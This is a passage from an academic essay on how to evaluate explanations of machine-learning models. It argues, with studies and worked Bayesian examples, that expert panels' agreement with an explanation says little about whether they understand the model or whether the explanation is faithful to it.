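The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from decisions made after seeing the model's rating, so the inferred beliefs partly reflect the model. Second, the researchers randomised whole job centres but calculated statistical significance by reshuffling individual cases. Six centres can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test that reshuffled the centres could not have given a p-value below 0.05, yet Wan and colleagues report several below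 0.01. They argue that a mere difference between centres would be unlikely to grow with the overlap, as their effect did. This is a fair point, but the study still needed more centres.

Experts also disagree with models that are wrong. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. An entomologist on the team had written the names, 21 of them deliberately wrong, and had made a heat map for each photograph that highlighted the parts she would have used to identify the animal. Of the 111 participants in the analysis, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology and 56 knew little or nothing about it. About half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated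 their trust in the system after every five photographs.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way, but it strongly affected the experienced participants. Those who saw the errors first had low trust, which hardly recovered during the run of correct names that followed. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". Only 8 of the 27 in this group said their trust had risen, while 21 of the 28 who saw the correct names first said theirs had fallen.

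Distrust is a sensible reaction to a classifier that is wrong more than half the time. But the two experienced groups had seen the same 40 results, so the evidence did not justify at least one group's final level of trust. A panel's opinion of a model may likewise depend on which results it sees first. The heat maps were reasonable throughout, so the experienced participants were reacting to the names rather than the explanations.

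### Studies with other participants

Bauer and colleagues ran an experiment with 607 members of the public before studying real-estate professionals. Participants decided whether to invest money with borrowers described by ten traits. Some saw only a model's predictions of who would repay, while others also saw explanations from LIME, which, like SHAP, divides a prediction among its variables. Participants initially gave most weight to agreeableness. The LIME explanations showed that agreeableness had little effect on the model's predictions, while competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment and patience raised it.

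When the explanations were no longer available, participants gave more weight than before to competitiveness and patience, in the directions they had already favoured, but went back to relying on agreeableness as they had originally. The explanations also made their decisions worse. When the model predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, participants with explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% among those who saw only the prediction. Participants with explanations made the right decision in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for the others. LIME had correctly shown that competitiveness lowered the model's estimate, but participants let this one fact, which matched their expectations, outweigh a prediction that had already taken it into account.

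In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) coined a term for a related tendency. They asked 136 online participants to judge eight answers to reading-comprehension questions, four right and four wrong. Most participants also saw explanations, as highlighted words in the source text or as a sentence or two of prose. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI system, though people had made some of them.

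Participants rated explanations of correct answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones. They also found highlights made by people more helpful than highlights calculated from the language model, even though the human highlights recorded what people had thought relevant and overlapped with the model's by only about a fifth. Pafla and colleagues suggest that participants judged the highlights against their own sense of which words mattered, and warn of "explanation confirmation bias". This is plausible, but participants did not mark the words they thought important before seeing the highlights, so nobody could check it directly.

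Satisfaction was a poor guide to usefulness in this experiment. Participants who trusted the system and liked its explanations less were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an effect of the design, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong. Still, participants were most accurate with the highlighting method that scored lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, although the differences in accuracy between conditions were not statistically significant.

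Other experiments suggest that people accept explanations quite readily even when they have few expectations. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed online workers a classifier's identification of a bird together with a visual explanation. The workers believed between 53.6% and 67.2% of the wrong identifications, depending on the explanation method. Most people have no firm opinion about a bird's exact species, so the workers probably believed these errors less because of confirmation bias than because, like the novices in the entomology experiment, they could not recognise them. The percentages also do not show how many errors the workers would have believed without an explanation.

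Expectations affect whether people want an explanation. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *"That's (Not) the Output I Expected!"*, showed 181 participants a text classifier's output with an explanation of either why it had chosen a category or why it had chosen that category instead of another. The first type suited people when the output matched their expectations, but neither type worked well when it didn't. In *The Challenges of Providing Explanations of AI Systems When They Do Not Behave like Users Expect* (2022), the same researchers asked participants what explanation they would like, and most wanted none when the output matched their expectations.

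Nourani and colleagues also noticed that their participants tended to consult the heat map when they had spotted an error, but not necessarily when they thought the name was right. A specialist on an expert panel who has just seen the diagnosis she expected may likewise only glance at the explanation, so her "yes, that makes sense" could be mostly about the diagnosis.

### Whether expertise weakens the effect

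There is little evidence on whether specialists are less prone to this than the public, and it does not point clearly in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found an asymmetry among both professionals and members of the public. However, the two groups had different tasks and explanations, and the researchers measured their beliefs in different ways, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable.

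Expertise gives people more expectations for a result to match or violate. The novices in the entomology experiment were unaffected by the order of the errors because they mostly didn't notice them. Among the real-estate professionals, the asymmetry depended on how confident a person was in the belief in question. If specialists are confident in more of their beliefs, they will resist contradiction more often than the public does. But more of their confident beliefs will be true, so more of that resistance will be justified. I therefore expect expertise to make the effect both stronger and less harmful, but none of these experiments tested that.

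In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report consistent results across raters' levels of expertise. They built a system in which a language model uses stored statistics to answer questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which of its filters respond to dogs. Fifteen people gave 612 ratings, with scores above 4 out of 5. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and beginners. The ratings were also a check on whether the answers reflected the stored statistics, so they provide little evidence about how either group reacts to a result that contradicts its beliefs.

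### Agreement, correctness and familiarity

In most of these experiments, the results people expected were also the correct ones, so the effect of expectation is hard to separate from the effect of correctness. In the entomology study, names that surprised experienced participants were nearly always wrong. Pafla and colleagues always paired a wrong answer with an explanation that supported it, so a participant who disliked the explanation may have been reacting to the error, to a poor argument or to a mismatch with their own reading of the text. Ordinary expert panels have the same problem, because most of what specialists expect in their own field is true.

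The effect of agreement is also hard to separate from that of familiarity. People disliked the rule that linked quality of living to record-making, even though it contradicted nothing they believed. In the job-centre experiment, the features that counted as agreement included age and past unemployment, which any counsellor thinks about daily. A list with four such features is easier to read than a list of obscure administrative codes. The comparison with the other job centres allows for some cases being easier to judge than others, but it cannot show whether the counsellors gained confidence because the list matched their expectations or because they recognised the items on it.

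Studies could separate agreement from correctness by using surprising results that are true and expected results that are false. Pazzani and colleagues came closest, since their unconstrained rules contradicted expectations but were neither clearly more accurate nor much easier to dismiss on the data. But they measured accuracy for each whole set of rules, so an expert who rejected a single backward rule may have been right about that rule.

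## How to tell understanding of a model from agreement with it

Someone who understands a model can use it, for example to work out what it will predict for a new case. Most of the experts in the experiments above did not do anything like this, and panel members who say "this makes sense" are only reporting their impression of a result. Researchers can test understanding directly, but an expert who merely agrees with a model can pass the most common test without understanding the model.

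### The feeling of understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. Participants learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of how 48 items worked. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

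Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. Researchers have since reported it in experts as well as novices. Meyers et al. (2023) reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Some of the fall may therefore be a general loss of confidence, which makes its size a rough measure of the overestimate at best.

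Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise the proposed causes. People overrate how well they remember what they have observed, and they get little practice at explaining complicated things. They also find it hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas they know at once whether they can name a country's capital. If they can name the main parts of a system, they tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

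This last cause matters most for expert panels, because a ranked list of risk factors is a list of parts. An endocrinologist who reads "glucose, body mass index, age" knows a lot about all three and how they contribute to gestational diabetes. She may be right that she understands the disease, but she may mistake that for understanding the model. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, list this kind of mistake among the illusions that affect scientists. Their example is believing that one understands how memories form because one understands the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form them.

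Philosophers of science have discussed the same feeling. Scientists often treat it as a sign that an explanation is right, but Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Ptolemy was certain that the earth lay at the centre of the universe, partly because this fitted his other beliefs. Trout attributes the feeling in many cases to two biases:

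- Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in one study estimated the chances of various outcomes. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months after the trip, 84% of them showed the bias.
- Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. When people put the odds that they were right about a common cause of death at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers have shown the same bias in their own fields.

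Hindsight bias is a particular problem for panels. A specialist who sees a list headed by glucose may feel that she could have predicted it, though she might have felt the same about a list headed by age. Trout adds that this feeling tends to stop people from looking for an explanation, because they think they already have one.

Trout holds that finding an explanation satisfying is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate. Darwin, for example, found natural selection satisfying, and he was right. An explanation of a model is accurate if it is faithful to the model, which a panel of experts cannot judge by looking at the explanation. The panel's satisfaction therefore can't establish that the explanation was good.

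The alternative is to look at what people can do. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* contrasts Trout with another philosopher, Henk de Regt, who thinks that understanding depends much more on context, but both identify it by abilities such as answering questions and making predictions. Shiffrin and colleagues use an example to show why new cases are needed. In the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Asking him about the original problem again would not have revealed this.

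### Testing the illusion on a model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who used SHAP values. They trained a random forest to predict the risk of default from seven facts about loan applicants, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, coloured red where a fact raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. They could also view more requests and invent applicants to see what the model would predict.

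Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part with a moderator present, and 107 others did so online. They wrote an explanation of how the model worked and then answered eight questions about its predictions. Six asked for the predicted risk in one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

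| Average rating of own understanding | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP values | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average the moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.9, so participants had learnt something, but less than they believed: a rating of 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the facts. The online group did not notice that they had overestimated their understanding while writing or answering the questions, and lowered their ratings only when they saw their scores.

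The scores do not show that the SHAP values were useless, because every group had seen the values before answering the questions. The questions were also hard enough that someone could know the model relies mainly on credit history and still put an applicant in the wrong band. Trout similarly points out that investigators can identify the causes of a plane crash without being able to predict the next one. A high score on a well-designed prediction test is therefore stronger evidence that someone understands a model than a low score on a prediction test is that they don't.

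Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks suggest they were comparing the model with their own beliefs. Some assumed that each fact would push the risk steadily in one direction, and called the model's behaviour illogical when it didn't. One noticed that self-employed people in rural areas received high risks and objected, "That does not make sense." Chromik and colleagues report that participants who drew such conclusions from a few facts often missed the influence of another fact, such as gender.

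These participants were laypeople, and Chromik and colleagues warn that physicians or risk managers may reason differently. But technical training does not seem to make confidence a reliable guide to understanding. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 23 data scientists a model of who survived the Titanic, with SHAP plots, and asked them ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The 11 novices answered 80.9% correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%, yet the experts were about as confident (6.1 out of 7, against the novices' 5.95). The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to the experts' habit of skimming the plots for what they needed, but with groups this small it could easily be chance.

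### Forward prediction and its flaw

Chromik and colleagues' questions were a form of forward prediction, a test of explanations that the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. A person receives an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts what the model will output, even if that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people who can do this understand why the model predicts as it does.

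González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that asking people to predict a model's output is a flawed test of whether they understand the model. When a model is usually right, a person who knows the subject can predict its output without knowing anything about the model.

Suppose that a model predicts whether each of 100 women will develop gestational diabetes, and that it is right about 90 of them. One obstetrician, who happens to be right about all 100, has never seen the model and simply gives her own diagnosis each time. A colleague with the same knowledge of obstetrics has also learnt that the model always predicts "no diabetes" when a woman's record lacks a glucose measurement, which accounts for six of its ten errors. An engineer has no medical knowledge but can work through the model's computation exactly. Their forward predictions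 would compare as follows:

| Person | Matches on the model's 90 correct outputs | Matches on its 10 errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician who ignores the model | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Obstetrician who knows about the missing measurements | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Engineer who can compute the output | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A researcher who reported only the totals would credit the first obstetrician with 90% understanding of a model she has never seen. Her colleague, who has learnt something important about the model, scores only six points more. Only the ten cases that the model gets wrong can distinguish these three people, because in the other 90 knowing the right answer and knowing the model lead to the same prediction.

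Experts make mistakes too, so the informative cases are those where the model's output differs from what the expert would have said. If she and the model are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, there are about 18 such cases in 100, nine where only the model is wrong and nine where only she is. An expert who ignores the model and gives her own answers will still match its output in about 82 cases, which is a high score.

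Ten informative cases are also too few for a precise estimate. A person who foresees six errors out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). A researcher can include more of the model's errors in the test, but must keep some correct outputs. Otherwise a participant who notices that the model keeps failing can score well by always predicting that it will be wrong.

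Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by how few mistakes a person makes in applying a model, and this measure can have the same flaw. An expert who relies on her own knowledge will seem to apply an accurate model better than an inaccurate one, even if the accurate model's rules are harder to follow. The measure can then reflect her agreement with the model, which it was meant to exclude.

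### An experiment with a good model and a foolish one

González and colleagues tested whether the flaw changes the conclusions researchers draw. Their models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. They trained one model to answer correctly, and it did so for about 75% of the questions. They trained another, using the same kind of neural network, to follow a foolish rule: find the last word of the question and select the first place where it occurs in the passage. If the question is when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, a model that follows this rule selects "recorded". This second model was right about 15% of the time.

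The researchers compared two ways of finding the words that influenced a model's output. Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a neutral input to the actual text. For both methods, participants saw the ten highest-scoring words highlighted, while a comparison group saw no highlights.

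The 123 participants were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 35 questions, they tried to select the same words as the model, then saw the model's answer. González and colleagues discarded the first 15 attempts as practice. They also ran every condition a second time with distractor sentences in the passages, which can mislead a model but rarely a human reader.

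In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of participants' answers that matched the model's answer, and the second is the share that matched the true answer.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, original passages | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Foolish model, original passages | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.22 |
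| Good model, with distractors | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.35 |
| Foolish model, with distractors | 0.12 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.18 |

If the researchers had tested only the good model on the original passages, as most earlier studies would have done, they would have concluded that integrated gradients were the better method (0.84 against 0.79). On the foolish model, where participants could not rely on the true answer, plain gradients did better (0.69 against 0.58). González and colleagues report statistical significance only for the gap on the foolish model. It is therefore safer to conclude that the test with the good model missed a real advantage of plain gradients than that the ranking reversed.

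With integrated gradients on the good model, participants' answers matched the truth slightly more often than they matched the model. Out of 100 questions, the model answers about 75 correctly, and a right answer to any of those matches both the model and the truth. Even if participants answered all 75 correctly, their other 9 matches with the model and 13 matches with the truth must come from the 25 questions that the model got wrong. So participants foresaw roughly nine or ten of the model's 25 errors, and more often gave the true answer. Their score of 0.84 for matching the model came mostly from questions that could not show whether they understood it.

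The comparison group's results fit the argument less well. Without highlights, people who simply answer the question should fairly often match a model that is right 75% of the time, but these participants matched it on only 45% of questions because they got fewer than half of the answers right themselves. They may have been hurrying, which González and colleagues say crowd workers have an incentive to do. Members of an expert panel would know their subject better, so they could score much higher from their own knowledge alone.

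The comparison group also never worked out the foolish rule, although it fits in one sentence and they saw the model's answer every time. Highlights clearly helped, but participants may have learnt either the rule or just how to find the model's answer among the ten highlighted words. An earlier forward-prediction study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by showing explanations during training and removing them for the test. González and colleagues object that this makes the task too hard to learn, so that participants fall back on their prior beliefs. Researchers can leave an explanation visible during the test if they claim only that it helps people while they are looking at it. To claim that people now understand the model, they should remove it, since a person who understood the foolish rule could apply it to any passage without highlights.

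In a second experiment, 48 other crowd workers saw the highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. Between the good model and the foolish one, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant. González and colleagues then replaced the foolish model with a mediocre one, a smaller network trained on the same questions as the good model. Its accuracy score was about 20 points lower than the good model's, but its highlights looked sensible. Participants now chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about what guessing would give.

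A researcher who had run only the easy comparison would have recommended integrated gradients. Participants only had to notice that one set of highlights was absurd, which they could do from their expectations alone. In the harder comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments on integrated gradients, against about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may still be more faithful and that an engineer might have made better use of them. The 85% for plain gradients also doesn't show that people understood either model, since they may have picked the highlights that came closer to their own reading of the passage.

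Researchers can remove expectations by inventing the subject matter. In some experiments, participants have predicted which recipes or medicines a system would recommend to aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. This works well for comparing forms of explanation but is less useful for studying a panel of obstetricians, who were chosen for what they know about real patients.

### Intruder tests

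Another kind of test asks people to find the item that does not belong. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, the algorithms that find topics in text. Participants see several words from one topic and an intruder. In the invented list "insulin, dose, orchard, injection, pump", most people would pick "orchard". If people cannot find the intruder, the topic probably has no meaning they can recognise.

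*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks down the activity inside a model into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually label each feature and test whether the label predicts when the feature is active. But a poor result may be due to the label rather than the feature, and some features may be recognisable but hard to put into words.

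Paulo and Belrose therefore used no labels. They took four short pieces of text that activated a feature and added an "intruder" that activated other features but not this one. The task was to pick out the intruder. They were the human testers themselves, and on 56 features of a small language model they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated strongly with theirs (0.85), though they were usually somewhat lower.

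This is better evidence than a panel's approval because every question has a right answer that depends on what happened inside the model. A person who finds a feature sensible but misjudges when it is active will lose points. The test in effect requires a small forward prediction about one part of the model.

The intruder test still depends heavily on human categories. People can find the intruder only if they recognise what the other texts share. If a feature responds to a real regularity in language for which people have no concept, they will fail, and the feature will count as uninterpretable. An endocrinologist might find the intruder for a feature that tracks a particular hormone disorder, while a layperson might fail on the same feature. Paulo and Belrose accept this dependence, since they call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell when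 it is active.

Passing also requires only a rough idea of what the feature responds to. Suppose four texts are about blood sugar and the intruder is about football. A person will pick the football text whether they think the feature responds to diabetes, to medicine in general or to laboratory measurements, so a correct answer doesn't distinguish between these three hypotheses about the model. Picking out an intruder about blood pressure would require a more precise idea.

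Finally, knowing when a feature is active is different from knowing what it does. Paulo and Belrose note that tests of whether a label predicts a feature's activity are purely correlational and may miss its effect on the model's output, and their own test has the same limitation. A feature could be active on every text about diabetes and have almost no influence on what the model writes. To test whether people know what a feature does, researchers have to change its activity and see whether people can predict how the output changes.

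Paulo and Belrose had also tried a stricter test of understanding in earlier work. They replaced features' true activity with activity predicted from descriptions of those features. If the descriptions capture what the features do, the model should work nearly as well after the replacement. They report mostly negative results.

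## When agreement with experts is evidence, and of what

A panel's approval does not test whether the experts understand a model, but it could still be evidence about the model. Experts know a great deal, and a model that had learnt the wrong things would presumably produce some results that looked wrong to them. Researchers seldom write this reasoning out. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Experts are mostly right about their subject.
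2. A sound model would reflect what experts know.
3. The explanation matches what experts know.
4. Therefore the model is sound, and the experts understand it.

### Gaps in the argument

Premise 1 is usually safe to assume, although experts in many fields have been confidently wrong about something. Premise 2 is also plausible, but it implies only that sound models tend to agree with experts, and the argument depends on unsound models disagreeing with them. If nearly every model of gestational diabetes, good or bad, ranked glucose as the top risk factor, that ranking would be little evidence that a particular model was good.

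The argument needs another premise, that the explanation is faithful to the model, because premise 3 is about the explanation and the conclusion is about the model. Experts cannot check this faithfulness by looking at the explanation. Understanding also appears only in the conclusion, since no premise mentions anything the experts can do with the model.

So when a panel approves of a list headed by glucose, a researcher might be tempted to draw any of four conclusions:

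- The result is true: high glucose does go with a higher risk of gestational diabetes.
- The model is sound: it predicts from relations like that one, and not from accidents of its data.
- The explanation is faithful: the model relied on glucose as much as the list indicates.
- The expert understands the model: she could work out what it would predict for the next woman.

Some of these conclusions can be true while others are false. Suppose a network had calculated each woman's risk from a code for the hospital that sent her record, and a separate program had then printed a list of textbook risk factors. The list would be true of pregnancy, but the other three conclusions would be false. If somebody then told the endocrinologist about the hospital code, she would understand the model quite well, but it would still be unsound.

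Agreement with experts should raise their confidence in a result only a little, because they mostly knew it already. The endocrinologist in the earlier calculation was already 95% sure, from her training, that a higher body mass index raises the risk. Averaging over the possibilities that the model was good or worthless, she expected it to be right about directions 70% of the time. When it reports the direction she expected, her confidence should rise from 95% to (0.95 × 0.7)/(0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), or about 98%.

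### A worked example

Soundness and faithfulness are harder to infer from agreement, because agreement depends on both. Suppose a model is sound with probability 0.6 and its explanation is faithful with probability 0.5, independently. A faithful explanation agrees with the experts 90% of the time if the model is sound and 20% if it is flawed. An unfaithful explanation, in this example, gives experts roughly what they expect whether or not the model is sound, so it agrees with them 80% of the time in both cases.

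There are four possible situations. Multiplying the probability of each by the chance of agreement in it gives the last column:

| Model | Explanation | Probability before the panel meets | Chance of agreement | Probability of this situation and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Sound | Flattering | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | Faithful | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
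| Flawed | Flattering | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 0.71, the overall chance that the panel agrees. Once it has agreed, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities as shares of that total:

- sound: (0.27 + 0.24)/0.71 = 0.72, up from 0.60
- faithful: (0.27 + 0.04)/0.71 = 0.44, down from 0.50

The panel's approval is therefore evidence that the model is sound, and also that the explanation misdescribes it. The panel approves of a faithful explanation only 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), because a faithful explanation sometimes reveals a flaw in the model. It approves of a flattering one 80% of the time, so its approval makes it somewhat more likely that the explanation is flattering. If the panel had objected instead, the probability that the explanation was faithful would have risen to 0.66, and the probability that the model was sound would have fallen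 to 0.31.

The usual argument requires both a sound model and a faithful explanation. The panel's approval raises the probability of having both from 0.30 to 0.27/0.71, or 0.38, which is still less than one half.

The fall in faithfulness depends on how well flattering explanations flatter. Here is the same calculation with only that number changed:

| How often an unfaithful explanation agrees | Probability of soundness after agreement | Probability of faithfulness after agreement |
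|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 62% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The panel approves of faithful explanations 62% of the time, so its approval becomes evidence against faithfulness if it approves of unfaithful ones more often than that. If an unfaithful explanation is mostly noise, such as a heat map with bright patches in random places, experts will usually reject it, and their approval is then quite good evidence of faithfulness. If it comes from a method that tends to highlight whatever looks important to people, their approval is evidence against faithfulness.

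The panel would be much more useful if everyone knew in advance that the explanation was faithful. Agreement would then raise the probability of soundness from 0.60 to 0.54/0.62, or 0.87. If everyone knew that the explanation was flattering, agreement would leave that probability at 0.60.

The direction of the effect also depends on how good people think the model is. For a developer who gives the model a 90% chance of being sound and accepts all the other original numbers, agreement raises the probability of faithfulness slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. The effect changes sign at about 86%. So two people can see the same approval and change their minds in opposite directions without either making a mistake. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) analyse this kind of disagreement in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. In their example, two doctors read the same cholesterol result and become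 surer of opposite diagnoses. This is reasonable if the meaning of the result depends on the patient's blood sugar and the doctors began with different beliefs about that. In the panel's case, the meaning of approval depends in the same way on whether the model is sound.

With the original numbers, showing the panel more explanations helps. If the panel approves five in a row, on unrelated cases, the probability of soundness reaches 0.81 and the probability of faithfulness recovers to 0.52. But this recovery depends entirely on flattering explanations agreeing with the panel slightly less often than faithful explanations of a sound model do. If both agreed 90% of the time, the probability of soundness could never exceed 0.75, however many explanations the panel approved, and the probability of faithfulness would fall towards 0.38.

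These figures are all hypothetical. For a real panel, nobody knows how often an unfaithful explanation would agree with the experts. Estimating that rate requires tests of the explanation method, because it can't be worked out from the panel's verdicts.

### The case for trusting what agrees with you

In the example, the panel legitimately relied on its beliefs about medicine. Scientists also rely on their beliefs when they judge one another's research. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of practising scientists. In both, people judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed.

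In the experiment, Koehler gave the students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. MacCoun (1998) reports in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that students with strong beliefs showed a stronger preference for studies that agreed with them. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent the survey, which was about extrasensory perception, to 195 parapsychologists, 38% of whom replied, and 131 sceptics, 30% of whom replied. Each respondent evaluated a description of an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied its result and its quality, for instance how well it separated the sender from the receiver and whether the judges were blind. Both groups rated the experiment higher when they liked its result. The effect was larger among the sceptics, but that difference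 was only marginally significant.

In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 participants state what they expected a study to find before they read about it. People who already believe one side may remember a study's methods as better simply because they know how it turned out, but these participants still rated the methods more favourably when the study confirmed their belief. They also rated the findings as more obvious, more important and more interesting.

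Some of this was probably bias, but prior beliefs can also justify doubting a result. A physicist who reads that a well-run experiment has demonstrated telepathy has good reason to suspect an undetected flaw, because flawed experiments are common and telepathy, as far as she knows, has never occurred. MacCoun, citing Koehler, notes that in a Bayesian analysis a person's prior belief may legitimately affect her conclusion if she judges the strength of the new evidence soundly and combines the two coherently. He doubts that people manage this. In a 1977 experiment he describes, reviewers rated versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. Those who received unwelcome results were significantly more likely to notice an accidental mistake in the manuscript. Reviewers who liked the results missed this mistake more often, which their prior beliefs cannot justify.

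*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) starts from the same Bayesian point, applied to newspapers. A reader who does not know how good a newspaper is will reasonably infer that it is better when its reports fit what she already believes. For example, someone who thinks it very unlikely that a certain politician took bribes will think less of a newspaper that reports that he did. In the model, a newspaper can therefore build a reputation for quality by slanting its reports towards its readers' beliefs, and it may do so even though the slant can leave everyone worse off, including newspapers.

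The readers' inference is rational, but it also gives news outlets a reason to slant their reports. The same could happen with explanations. If developers choose explanation methods by how well experts like them, they will keep some that are good at producing the explanations experts expect, and the panel's approval will gradually become weaker evidence. In the worked example, the figure of 80% would rise. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when readers also receive independent evidence about what is true. For an explanation, that would be evidence about what the machine-learning model does, obtained without asking whether experts find the explanation convincing.

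Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, predicted something very similar for interpretability research. She distinguishes two strategies:

- A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its form allows. If the form is a decision tree with at most ten levels, for example, it is the tree of that size that best reproduces the model's outputs.
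- A persuasive explanation gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits.

Persuasion in this sense is often harmless. Herman counts cutting a tree from forty levels to ten so that people can follow it as persuasion. She worries about what happens when researchers evaluate explanations by asking users. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations, so when users are wrong about the subject, an explanation will at some point score better for resembling their error, even if that makes it less faithful or more complicated. Methods with good scores get published, and other researchers build on them without necessarily knowing why they scored well.

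This is a position paper and includes no experiment measuring the size of the effect. It mainly recommends first producing the most faithful explanation available and evaluating it against the model, then simplifying or adapting it for the reader in a separate step. Developers could then see how much accuracy was lost in the adaptation.

Herman also suggests adding the user's beliefs, with an explicit weight, to the formula that the explanation method minimises. Besides the usual penalty for departing from the model, the formula would include a penalty of C × (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)², summed over cases, where C runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model estimates a woman's risk at 0.34 and her doctor expects 0.50. With C at 0, the best explanation implies a risk of 0.34. With C at 1, and an equally weighted squared penalty for departing from the model, it implies 0.42,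 which neither the model nor the doctor had estimated. An explicit weight at least lets a developer turn this compromise off, whereas nobody knows how much weight expectations carry when a panel's reactions shape the design informally.

### Counting a belief twice

The Bayesian defence allows a person to use each belief only once. The endocrinologist was confident about body mass index, so when the model agreed with her, she had good reason to raise the probability that the model was good from 50% to about 63%. The same agreement raised her confidence about body mass index to 98%. Both changes are correct and come from a single calculation. But if she then reread the report and reasoned that a model this good, agreeing with a fact this certain, deserved even more trust, repeating the calculation would raise the probability for the model to about 75% and for her own belief to about 99%, although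 she had learnt nothing new.

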